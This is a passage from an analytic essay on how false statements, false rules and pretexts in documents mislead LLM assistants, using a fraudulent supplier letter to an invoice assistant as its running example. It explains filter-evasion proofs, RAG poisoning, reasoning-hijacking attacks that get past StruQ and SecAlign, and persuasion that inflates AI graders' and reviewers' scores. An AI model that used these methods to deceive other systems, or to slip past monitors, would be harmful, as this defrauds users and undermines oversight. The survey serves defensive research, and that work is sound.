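Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that reads prompts before a language model does and runs much faster than the model. Filters in use are often like this, since a very large one would add cost and delay. The paper proves that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts that make it produce harmful output, and no filter much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from the innocent ones.

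The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard example, the solver has to compute

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two large secret primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Anyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row, and extra processors don't speed this up. In the proof, such a puzzle locks away a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't.

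The result therefore assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, to make the puzzle look random. The 2025 paper has variants that hold against any polynomial-time filter, which is roughly any filter that is practical to run. In these variants, either the attacker and the model share a secret key, which requires one-way functions, or the model has a public key, which requires public-key encryption.

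This is an existence result about a model that the researchers construct for the purpose. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress that the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is already vulnerable. Ball and colleagues accept that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that an outside filter should work with any model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good argument for a regulator who has to police models without seeing inside them, but it matters less to a company that has chosen one well-tested model for its invoices.

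The 2026 paper adds a small experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model break its own rules. Llama Guard 2 let 34% of them through and ShieldGemma let 79% through. These are poor results, but both filters are fairly small and now old, and ordinary misses like these would occur whether or not the theorem were true.

The theorem is about harmful requests that a filter is too slow to uncover, not about lies. Nothing in the supplier's letter is hidden, and even a slow clerk can read all of it. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, so more computing might let a filter catch those hidden requests. More computing would not help it distinguish an honest letter from a misleading one with the same text.

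Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters on a model's output, which holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model. In this theorem, the harm becomes apparent only later, through a process in the world that neither the model nor the filter can consult. This is a little more like paying the wrong account, though the proof still relies on hiding something behind a puzzle.

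In *Position*, an earlier paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) discuss what they call semantic censorship, in which a filter permits or forbids text according to its meaning. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. So if a text contains a program, no filter can always determine whether running it would do something forbidden. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

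Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a user can ask a model to answer in any reversible code, and the filter has no information about which code the user can read. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a forbidden answer in code. A filter that must forbid every coded version of any text it forbids can therefore only forbid everything or nothing.

As in the case of the identical letters, one text has two possible readings, and the fact that decides between them isn't in the text. But Glukhov and colleagues consider a user who works with the model to get around the filter, whereas the clerk who opens the supplier's letter is the victim. They also say that their second argument proves nothing about filters on input, and the letter is input.

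In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a more recent proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. Vassilev extends the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. This proof also concerns prompts that make a model disregard its rules, but an assistant that pays a thief because it believes a false letter may not have disregarded any.

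## False statements that change what the model believes

If a false account number gets past every filter, the outcome depends on what the model does with it. Here, a model *believes* a statement if it answers and acts as if the statement were true, regardless of what happens inside the model.

### Stored knowledge and retrieved text

A language model can get a fact from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, or from the text in its input. Researchers call the information stored in the parameters the model's parametric memory. Both sources affect the probability of the next token at the same time, and the basic design has no separate step for deciding which is more reliable. A model may compare them in writing before it answers, but only if its training or instructions lead it to.

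A model's parametric memory (what it learned in training) has gaps and goes out of date, and the model often fills a gap with an invented answer. Developers reduce this problem with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which search software finds passages related to the user's question and adds the best matches to the model's input. The model then bases its answer on those passages, which means it has to follow them when they conflict with its parametric memory. Otherwise, it might name a former prime minister even when a retrieved news article names the current one.

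A model that defers to correct passages will also defer to false ones unless it can tell them apart. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this the Grounding Paradox, because the deference that reduces invented answers also makes an agent easier to deceive. They also argue that training mostly discourages models from disputing the information they receive.

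Probability theory gives a standard for how far a passage should move a reader. Let $C$ be a claim and $E$ the passage that makes it. Bayes' rule, written in odds, is

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\neg C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the odds the reader gave the claim before seeing the passage. The second is how much more likely such a passage is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose it is 20 times more likely. A reader who had put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against the claim should still put them at 50 to 1 against. A reader with no prior opinion, who started at even odds, should now think the claim 20 times more likely to be true than false.

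A language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, so only experiments can show how closely its answers follow it.

### Early experiments with contrary evidence

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test on eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They first asked each model factual questions without any documents and recorded its answers and supporting explanations. For each answer, they then picked a contrary one and had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting it. They dropped cases where a passage didn't clearly support its intended answer, or where the model changed its answer when shown its own explanation. Finally, they asked the questions again with passages attached and let the model choose its original answer, the contrary answer or "uncertain".

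Their main measure is the memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c},$$

where $f_m$ counts how often the model kept its original answer and $f_c$ how often it switched to the contrary one. When the models saw two contrary passages and nothing else, the ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 on questions about particular people, places and works. In other words, both nearly always switched. When they saw one passage on each side, the ratio rose to 43.0% and 65.4%. For the best-known subjects, GPT-4 kept its answer about 80% of the time.

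This roughly follows Bayes' rule, since a reader should be harder to persuade on subjects it knows well. Other results don't fit the rule, such as the finding that with one passage on each side, just changing which came first shifted the ratios of PaLM2 and Llama2-7B by more than 30 percentage points.

The contrary passages also had to make sense. Earlier researchers made theirs by swapping a name in a correct text, which produced sentences that called London the capital of the United States but still mentioned the Washington Monument. Models largely ignored these. They were much more likely to accept passages that ChatGPT had written from scratch, and an attacker can write a coherent passage too.

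The experiment overstates how easily false passages changed the models' answers, for two reasons. The models were instructed to answer from the evidence supplied, so some of the changes came from following that instruction. Some of the contrary passages were also correct. GPT-4's original answers to these questions were wrong almost half the time, and in one example the contrary passage corrects a model's mistake about who produced a film. But Xie and colleagues found that the models also followed many false passages.

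*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) reports that, when choosing between documents, models relied too heavily on how relevant a text was to the question. Edits that raised a text's relevance made it substantially more persuasive, while many stylistic changes of the kind that influence people had no effect or a negative one. An attacker can exploit this by writing about exactly what the user is asking, as the supplier's letter does when the user asks about paying the supplier.

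A model's confidence is not a reliable sign of whether its evidence can be trusted. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models' confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable a piece of evidence was, although irrelevant evidence usually lowered it. An assistant told to hold any payment when its confidence is low might therefore let a fraudulent one through because its confidence is high.

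*PoisonedRAG* (2024) demonstrated an attack in which the attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then plants texts in the collection that a RAG system searches. The attack succeeds if the model gives that answer to the question. With five planted texts per question in a collection of millions of texts, it succeeded 90% of the time. The defences the researchers tried were not sufficient.

Five planted texts among several million can affect the model's answer because the model receives only the few passages that the search software ranks highest, and the attacker writes the planted texts for that one question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the passages retrieved. That may take many planted texts on a well-documented subject, but an obscure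 one may have no correct text to outnumber, so a single false text could be enough.

### False passages in a fact-checking task

Zhan and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test. They gave five agents a search tool and asked them to judge 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection of real-world claims with verdicts. Each search returned ten passages, and software between the agent and the tool replaced one, three or five of them with false ones. Google's Gemini models wrote the false passages, and none of the agents used a Gemini model, so no agent read text that its own model had written.

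The researchers measured what they call the drift rate, the share of verdicts that were wrong, leaving out the cases where the agent declined to give one:

$$DR = P(r \neq y \mid r \neq \bot).$$

Here $r$ is the agent's verdict, $y$ is the correct verdict, and $\bot$ means the agent abstained. An agent that notices a contradiction and says it can't decide doesn't add to the drift rate.

The five models date from 2024. Without any false passages, they got 7.9% of their verdicts wrong. The error rate rose to 40.2% with one false passage in ten, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. Zhan and colleagues later ran the five-in-ten test on newer models, using 100 cases for each. The last column of the table gives the result for a newer model from the same family.

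| Agent | No false passages | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 5 in 10 | Newer model, 5 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% | GPT-5.2: 39.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% | Qwen3.5: 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% | DeepSeek-V3.2: 52.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% | none tested |

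The first false passage added about 32 percentage points to the error rate, the next two added about 16, and the last two added only 2. One passage may have had such a large effect, despite the finding that planted texts must outnumber correct ones, because few of the other nine passages settled the claim either way. A false passage that directly addressed the question would then have had little to contradict it. That seems plausible for the detailed claims that fact-checkers look into. In one case, GPT-4o read a planted passage about a 2020 New Zealand law, judged a false claim about what the law allows to be true, and gave its confidence as high.

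All four families improved. The average error rate was 42.5% for the five newer models, which include Kimi K2.5, and 58.4% for the older five. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the newer models, got more than a quarter of its verdicts wrong. Zhan and colleagues don't report the newer models' error rate without false passages, so it isn't clear how many of these mistakes the false passages caused. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have successors, which may do better.

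The style of the false passages also mattered. The team wrote each passage in three versions: scholarly, with citations and statistics; neutral, like a news agency report; and informal, like a rumour. The neutral version misled the 2024 agents most, at 54.8%, against 42.4% for the scholarly version and 36.9% for the rumour. All five agents did worst with the neutral version. The researchers suggest that training has made models wary of overtly persuasive text, though they didn't test this explanation. Either way, the finding is bad for the invoice company, because a notice of new bank details is normally a few neutral sentences with no argument.

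Zhan and colleagues also tested the effect of hedging by pairing claims that were identical except that one version was cautious, using phrases such as "results suggest", and the other was confident. Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of the cautious true claims and 6.8% of the confident ones. The wording made little difference on false claims, with error rates of 43.1% for the cautious versions and 45.7% for the confident ones. The researchers call the higher rejection rate for cautious true claims the "Punishment of Honesty" and warn that an attacker could get a true claim rejected by hedging it.

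The evidence for this idea is thin. The published percentages correspond to about ten errors on the cautious true claims and five on the confident ones across all five agents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect also came entirely from two agents, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-4o made no errors on true claims in either form.

The same paper describes a second kind of deception, in which the researchers added fake papers to an index of 9,878 genuine ones and arranged their references so that an agent following them would loop. GPT-4o followed the fake references in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Llama-3 did so in only 5.6%, but mostly because it hardly used the tools. Newer models were no better at avoiding these traps and followed the fake references in 72.7% of runs on average, the same as the four older agents once Llama-3 is left out. So an agent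 can become more sceptical about what a passage claims and still assume that the sources it cites exist.

Zhan and colleagues also tested two simple defences. The first, a version of spotlighting, prompted the agent to scrutinise what its tools returned. It cut the success rate of false passages from 41% to 14%, but it also cut the share of tasks that agents completed with honest material from 83% to 54%. The second defence flagged text that a language model finds unusually hard to predict. It lowered the success rate to 22% and the completion rate to 48%. These tests were small and exploratory, but they fit the earlier argument that a general warning makes a model doubt true passages as well as false ones.

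### False medical advice in clinical notes

A fact-checking agent's task implies that a claim may be false, but most office work carries no such warning. A study of medical text by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, is closer to office work in this respect. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* says the team used real hospital discharge summaries with one invented recommendation added, common health myths from the social media site Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered summary included advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance.

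Mount Sinai says the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, but HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* gives 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the models accepted false information from roughly 32% of the material overall. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports 46.1% for the hospital notes and 8.9% for the Reddit posts.

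Mount Sinai quotes Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, as concluding that a claim's wording influences these models more than its accuracy does. The gap between notes and posts doesn't fully support this, because the two also contained different falsehoods. Common health myths probably appear many times in the models' training data, often next to a correction, while a recommendation that a physician invented for the study can't have appeared there. So stored knowledge could explain part of the gap, and the formal style of the hospital notes could explain the rest.

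Another part of the study gives better evidence for the effect of wording. Each false claim appeared once in neutral form and ten more times, each time with a different kind of faulty argument. Dennstädt reports that most of these arguments made models less likely to accept the claim. Adding that many people agreed with it cut acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average. Two kinds of argument made models more likely to accept the claim, an endorsement from an experienced senior clinician and a warning that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences.

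This partly agrees with the result on neutral news style. In both studies, a bare statement usually misled models more than one that visibly tried to persuade, and informal text misled them least. The studies differ on authority, which made the false medical advice more misleading but not the scholarly passages. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that a senior doctor's approval looks normal in a hospital record, whereas a search result full of citations looks like an attempt to persuade.

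The models also varied widely, with GPT-4o accepting 10.6% of the false statements and some others more than 60%. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. Models tuned for medical use did consistently worse than general ones, according to a summary from *The Lancet* in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.

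GPT-4o's 10.6% is much lower than the 37.3% of wrong verdicts it gave in the fact-checking test with just one false passage. The comparison is loose because the two studies measured different things. Still, the difference is what one would expect if stored knowledge protects a model, since GPT-4o was trained on far more text about medicine than about the details of New Zealand law.

### A contest that never took place

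In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested public chatbots by publishing a false article on his own website. It claimed that hot-dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters and ranked him first, citing a South Dakota championship he had made up. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claims as fact within 24 hours, he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The interviewer then searched for the subject of his second false article, traffic police who use hula hoops, and Google's AI summary repeated that claim too.

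*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account of how the systems differed. Claude wasn't fooled. The others sometimes remarked that the article might be a joke, and seemed to take it more seriously for a while after Germain added a line denying that it was satire. The denial came from the same page as the claim, so it should have carried hardly any weight. The post's title is slightly misleading, because a chatbot that repeats an article within a day almost certainly found it by searching the web, which doesn't require any change to its training.

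This stunt had no controls and doesn't show how often such a trick works, but it illustrates why obscure questions are risky. Nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology reporters, so Germain's page was the only evidence on the subject, and the models had no stored knowledge to compare it with. Germain likewise advises people to trust AI answers on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, but to check the original source for product recommendations, local businesses and recent events.

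A planted claim can fail when a competing one is already online. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that put herself first, but the chatbot she tried still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because several pages now mentioned his victory, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he's right, the chatbot in effect counted pages, including the correction, even though they all went back to one invented source.

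Germain told Scientific American that he had found commercial examples, in which AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online, and answers about personal finance drew on promotional material. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

### The supplier's new account

The letter in version 3 is more like the hot-dog article than a false claim about the capital of France, because the model's training didn't cover this supplier's bank details. Xie and colleagues discarded questions for which a model had no answer of its own, so their experiment doesn't cover this case directly. But if coherent text could nearly always displace an answer that a model already had, it should work even more reliably when the model has none.

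The old account number on file is little help in checking the letter, because the letter says the account has changed. Any false claim that something has recently changed is harder to detect than one that simply contradicts what the reader knows, because it accounts for the difference.

The model's training data probably included warnings that false notices of new bank details are a common fraud, and this could make it cautious. But nobody has asked the invoice assistant to check whether the letter is true. The fact-checking agents had exactly that job, and they still went wrong in a large share of cases. These differences could affect version 3's success rate in opposite directions, so the drift rates can't serve as an estimate of it.

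A model that weighed evidence perfectly would not solve the problem either. In the earlier example, three of 100 identical letters came from thieves. By Bayes' rule, a reader who has only the letter should be 97% confident that it is honest. A perfect reasoner who paid whenever it was 97% confident would therefore still pay all three thieves.

The company's policy of phoning the supplier protects it. Even if the assistant believes the letter completely, the money will be safe as long as the assistant follows the policy. To get paid, the thief must also get the assistant to skip the call.

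## False rules that change how the model judges

A false rule can make the assistant skip the call by changing the standard it uses to decide whether a call is necessary. The rule doesn't have to misstate any fact about the payment.

A user's request often leaves room for a false rule because it doesn't say what standard to apply. Someone who asks an assistant to pick out spam, for example, rarely defines spam, so the model uses a standard it learned in training. If an email contains a different standard, the model may still sort spam as the user asked but use the email's definition instead.

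### Turning a common sign into a requirement

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) ran the main experiments on this kind of attack in *Reasoning Hijacking*. They define reasoning hijacking as an attack that leaves the user's instruction unchanged and adds text that changes the model's answer without directly ordering a particular answer or a new task.

The attack relies on a criterion that sounds reasonable but the item doesn't meet. Many spam emails contain links, for example, but some don't. If a spam email without a link comes with a rule that only emails with links count as spam, a model that accepts the rule will let the email through.

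Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of spam and 40% of honest emails contain a link. By Bayes' rule, the absence of a link should then multiply the odds that an email is spam by

$$\frac{P(\text{no link} \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{no link} \mid \text{honest})} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

If the rest of the email puts the odds of spam at 99 to 1, a missing link should lower them only to almost 50 to 1, provided the link is independent of the other evidence. The false rule makes a common sign of spam a requirement, in effect replacing the 0.3 with zero. The odds of spam then fall to zero, whatever else the email contains.

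A model can reason correctly from a false rule and still get the wrong answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, Google's Gemma-3-27B read an abusive comment, called it highly offensive, and then classified it as non-toxic because it didn't fit the narrow definition in the added text. The same model classified a scathing film review as positive because the reviewer had complained about the graphics, and under the false rule only complaints about the plot and a lack of originality counted as negative.

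### Results with warnings and with trained models

Liu and colleagues used three yes-or-no tasks: detecting spam among 1,000 emails, toxic remarks among 1,000 online comments, and negative opinions among 2,000 film reviews. They tested five open models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters: two Qwen3 models, Mistral-3.2-24B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each attempt added text to the end of one item, and it succeeded if the model classified the item correctly without the text but incorrectly with it. For comparison, the researchers tried six attacks that order the model to give a particular answer.

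The first defences tested consisted only of wording in the prompt. On spam with Qwen3-4B, a warning about malicious instructions cut the success rate of an attack combining several kinds of command from 100% to 64.2%, but cut the rate for false rules only from 92.7% to 86.9%. The difference was larger on toxic comments, where the command attack's success rate fell from 55.2% to 7.5% and that of false rules from 89.9% to 85.4%. With Gemma-3-27B, false rules succeeded more than 93% of the time on every task, with or without a warning.

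This is expected if the warning works as intended. The warning tells the model to focus on the email and not to follow commands in it, and a statement about what counts as spam seems relevant to judging the email.

The researchers then tested StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore commands in a document. The table compares false rules with the most successful of the six command attacks in each case.

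| Task | Defence | False rules | Best command attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | StruQ | 47.3% | 18.1% |
| Toxic comments | SecAlign | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| Film reviews | StruQ | 56.1% | 11.0% |
| Film reviews | SecAlign | 22.8% | 3.7% |
| Spam | StruQ | 58.9% | 39.6% |
| Spam | SecAlign | 55.3% | 84.8% |

False rules did clearly better than every command in four of the six cases. SecAlign kept their success rates fairly low on comments and reviews, so training against commands may also offer some protection against false rules. The comparison has no figures for the same models without StruQ or SecAlign, so it's hard to tell how much protection it offers.

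Both defences did best on toxic comments, the only task where the user's prompt defined the category. The prompt described a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion. A model trained to put its user's text first might resist a false definition better if the user has supplied a true one, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. The definition gave little protection to models without such training. False rules still succeeded on toxic comments 89.9% of the time with Qwen3-4B and 93.7% with Gemma-3-27B.

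To check that the models were still doing the user's task, the researchers added a further request to the spam prompt, such as answering in a particular format or reporting what the email reveals about its sender. When attacked with false rules, Gemma-3-27B complied in 98% of cases for three of the requests and in 76% for the one about the sender. It complied with the sender request only 69% of the time without an attack, so the lower figure doesn't indicate that the false rules disrupted the task. Command attacks reduced compliance to below 50% on every request. A monitor that checks whether an assistant has abandoned its task could catch many of the command attacks but would probably miss the false rules.

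### How well the claim holds up

Liu and colleagues claim more broadly that defences against commands miss false rules. The prompt-based defences don't reliably stop commands either. The command attack that reached 84.8%, which builds up to its order gradually through an invented conversation, also succeeded every time against Qwen3-4B under all of these defences. However, it needed about twice as much added text as the false rules and did much worse in some tests on Gemma-3-27B.

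Besides the rule, the attack text imitates the layout of an instruction and of a model's own reasoning, applies the rule to the item, and states the wrong answer as its conclusion. It therefore partly resembles the forged records that Choi and colleagues studied. When the researchers left out the made-up reasoning, the success rate on spam fell from 92.7% to 59.2% with Qwen3-4B and from 96.1% to 45.5% with Gemma-3-27B. Meaningless filler text flipped about 30% of Gemma's correct spam verdicts, perhaps because nonsense at the end of an honest email makes it look like spam. With Gemma, the rule without the made-up reasoning was therefore only about 15 percentage points more successful than filler.

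In another variant, the researchers removed the stated answer and the imitation of a reasoning block but kept the rule and the remark that the email didn't meet it. The attack still succeeded 92.3% of the time on Gemma, so it doesn't depend on telling the model what to answer. However, unlike the bare rule, this variant also falsely attributed the rule to the application's own settings. The experiment can't separate the effect of the false attribution from the effect of applying the rule to the email.

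Anyone who read the altered emails would notice the addition, which averaged 200 tokens and discussed how to classify the email. Being noticeable matters more in a supplier's letter, which a clerk might open, than in spam, which companies filter so that people don't have to read it.

A yes-or-no task also makes the attack look more powerful than it might be elsewhere, because there is only one wrong answer and any change to a correct answer counts as a success. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to open-ended writing or to agents that work in several steps. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and each resisted the attack better on some tasks than on others. But every model failed more than 80% of the time on at least one task against a good attacking model.

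Across the fifteen combinations of model and task, attacks tended to succeed more often where the model was more accurate without an attack (a correlation of 0.616). Liu and colleagues suggest that models do well on easy tasks by relying on superficial signs, and that a false rule can replace one such sign with another. This is plausible, but fifteen data points from five models aren't much evidence for it.

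The attack left a trace inside the models. The Focus Score, an existing measure, estimates how much a model attends to its original instruction while it reads. The score dropped less with false rules than with commands, but still enough to distinguish attacked items from clean ones. A company that runs its own model and can inspect its internals could use the score to help detect these attacks. But the clean items had no added rule, so the test doesn't show whether the score can distinguish a false rule from an honest explanation of a relevant standard, which might draw the model's attention in much the same way. An adaptive attacker might also find a false rule that draws less attention.

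### Rhetoric in place of a rule

A text can also shift a model's standard without stating a rule. A maths grader should mark a solution by whether it is correct, so if flattery raises the mark, the model is no longer judging by correctness alone. Researchers have tested this effect on a wider range of models than they have tested the false rules on.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models mark incorrect solutions to maths problems on a scale of 0 to 5, with and without a sentence of persuasion. The seven kinds of persuasion included flattery, pity, a claim that an expert had approved the solution, and an appeal to be consistent with earlier marks. The effects were small. The largest increase among the four models reported in detail was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average mark on one set of problems from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o's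 marks never rose by more than 4.2%, and they fell on all six sets of problems when the solution claimed that most people agreed with it. In the medical study, the same kind of argument also made models less likely to accept a false claim.

Combining two kinds of persuasion had a stronger effect, raising one model's average mark by as much as 10.6%. An instruction to ignore persuasion helped against some kinds but not others, and asking the model to reason step by step tended to make the bias worse, because the model included the persuasive claims in its reasoning. But even without any persuasion, those four graders gave these incorrect solutions average marks between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5, so most of a student's undeserved mark would come from the grader's leniency.

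Claimed authority may matter more in other subjects. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) compared endorsements from people at four levels of expertise on scientific, legal and medical questions. The endorser's apparent rank tended to affect how readily models abandoned their own reasoning, even though the questions had fixed answers. In Hwang and colleagues' study, by contrast, citing an expert slightly lowered the marks GPT-4o gave on five of the six sets of problems.

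Studies of AI systems that review scientific papers report larger effects. In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never happened, then gave them to a panel of three OpenAI models. They set two acceptance thresholds for the panel using 200 real submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Papers that claimed spectacular improvements did best, with 67% accepted under the stricter threshold and 82% under the looser one. ICLR itself accepted about 32% of its real submissions.

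Between 31% and 52% of the fabricated papers drew integrity concerns from at least one reviewer, depending on how the generator had presented them. Those concerns often had little effect on the score, and a reviewer that suspected fabrication could still recommend acceptance. Jiang and colleagues also asked the models to tell 50 real papers from 50 fabricated ones. The best result was 67% correct, and most were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

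However, the 82% mostly measures belief in false statements. Many of these papers would have deserved acceptance if their spectacular results had been real, and a reviewer with only the text can't tell whether anyone ran the experiment. To isolate the effect of presentation, researchers have to keep a paper's findings the same and change only how it describes them.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rewrite the framing and discussion of more than 500 recent papers in response to a reviewer's comments, leaving the data, figures and equations unchanged. The average score from the reviewers (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini) rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Reinterpreting a paper's contribution helped much more than polishing the prose. Emphasising strengths usually worked, but trying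 to explain away weaknesses often backfired. The reviewers sometimes treated a limitation as solved when the paper had only discussed it.

A larger experiment found smaller and less consistent effects. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced 4,080 rewrites of 120 conference submissions and gave them to five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each basic rewrite changed one feature of the writing in one direction. Emphasising a paper's favourable comparisons more raised the average score by 0.29 points, and emphasising them less lowered it by 0.30. Fancier or simpler vocabulary made almost no difference. The effects varied between reviewers, and some rewrites meant to help a paper lowered its score. A stricter reviewing prompt lowered the average score by 1.36 points but didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive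 to rhetoric.

Yang and colleagues may have found a bigger effect because their system kept revising each paper and retained the version the reviewer scored highest. Some of the gain could also be luck, because most of their papers started with scores in the range for rejection. Li and colleagues found that low scores tended to rise after a rewrite and high scores tended to fall, which happens whenever scores contain random error.

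Several of these experiments suggest that models penalize honest caution, at least in scientific papers. Zhan and colleagues had only thin evidence for this. Li and colleagues found that more cautious claims of novelty lowered a paper's score by 0.35 points, while bolder ones raised it by only 0.19. *When AI reviews science* (2026) likewise reports a consistent penalty for cautious phrasing and almost no reward for bold phrasing. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, found that AI reviewers reward confident language. The three studies differ on how much boldness helps, but in each of them more cautious writing fared worse than bolder writing.

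Employers who use models to screen CVs face a similar problem. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added one sentence of praise, with no new facts, to one of ten equally good CVs. The CV moved up in 86.2% of trials with DeepSeek-V3.2, by about four places on average, but in only 7.4% with GPT-4o-mini. Because the model had to rank equal candidates, the praise could act as a tiebreaker. When half the candidates had five more years of experience, praise still moved a less experienced candidate up three places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2, but had practically no effect with GPT-4o-mini. The advantage shrank as more candidates praised themselves and nearly disappeared once about 80% did.

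Presentation can affect a ranking even when nobody is trying to cheat. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that small open models changed 28.5% to 45.6% of their comparisons between two candidates when invented CVs were rewritten without changing the qualifications. An applicant's choice of layout can therefore decide a close contest. These percentages overstate how often rewriting made the models wrong, because some changes corrected an earlier mistake and others were only from a tie to a preference or the reverse.

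### The exemption in the supplier's letter

Version 4 of the supplier's letter states that changes confirmed in writing need no telephone check. Like the rule about links in spam, this rule narrows a category until the case in question falls outside it. Here the category is changes that require a phone call, and the letter exempts itself because it is a written confirmation.

The assistant has one advantage over the models that sorted spam, because the company has told it the standard. But defining a toxic comment in the prompt didn't help ordinary models much, and the letter claims an exception to the company's policy rather than openly contradicting it. Real policies often have exceptions that nobody has written into an assistant's instructions. On the other hand, the letter contains one sentence and no made-up reasoning, and a bare rule worked much less well in the experiments. None of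 the studies tested an exemption from a payment check, so the company can't use their success rates to estimate how often version 4 would work.

A false rule is easier to reject than a false account number. A supplier is the right source for its own bank details, so the assistant can't dismiss them just because they came in the supplier's letter. But a supplier has no authority over how the company checks its payments. If the letter claims an exemption from those checks, the assistant can ignore the claim without working out whether the letter is honest, since even a genuine supplier couldn't grant one. A company could give its assistant a general instruction to take facts from letters but standards only from company policy.

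The company's own policy then needs protection too. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI graders, describes one that edits only the grading guidelines. The grader's verdicts change on subjects the attacker chose, but its results on standard tests stay normal. Similarly, if an outsider edited the payment policy file, tests with ordinary invoices might not reveal the change.

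Taking standards only from the company also doesn't suit every task. If the clerk asks whether a delivery meets the terms of a contract, the assistant has to apply the standards in the contract. Because the assistant is supposed to look for rules there, a false one would be as hard to spot as a false account number in a letter about a change of bank.

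## Pretexts that lead an agent to act

Unlike a false statement or a false rule, which changes an assistant's conclusions, a pretext changes what the assistant does next. Version 5 of the supplier's letter says that the company's payment records must go to an "audit portal" to complete the reconciliation, and the assistant can send them.

### How an agent picks its next step

An agent works in a loop. It reads something, such as a letter or a web page, chooses an action, carries it out and reads the result. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoginTrap*, write the choice at step $t$ as

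$$a_t = \Pi(s_t, T, B, H_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the action, $T$ is the user's task, $B$ is background information from the user, $H_t$ is the history of earlier steps, and $s_t$ is what the agent has just read. $\Pi$ is the agent together with its model. An attacker who can't alter the task, the background or the history can still change the action by changing $s_t$.

Users rarely list the steps they want an agent to take. A clerk who asks it to deal with the mail doesn't mention opening attachments, looking up suppliers or matching payments against invoices. The agent has to work out these steps, partly from the documents themselves, and would be useless if it refused every step the user hadn't named.

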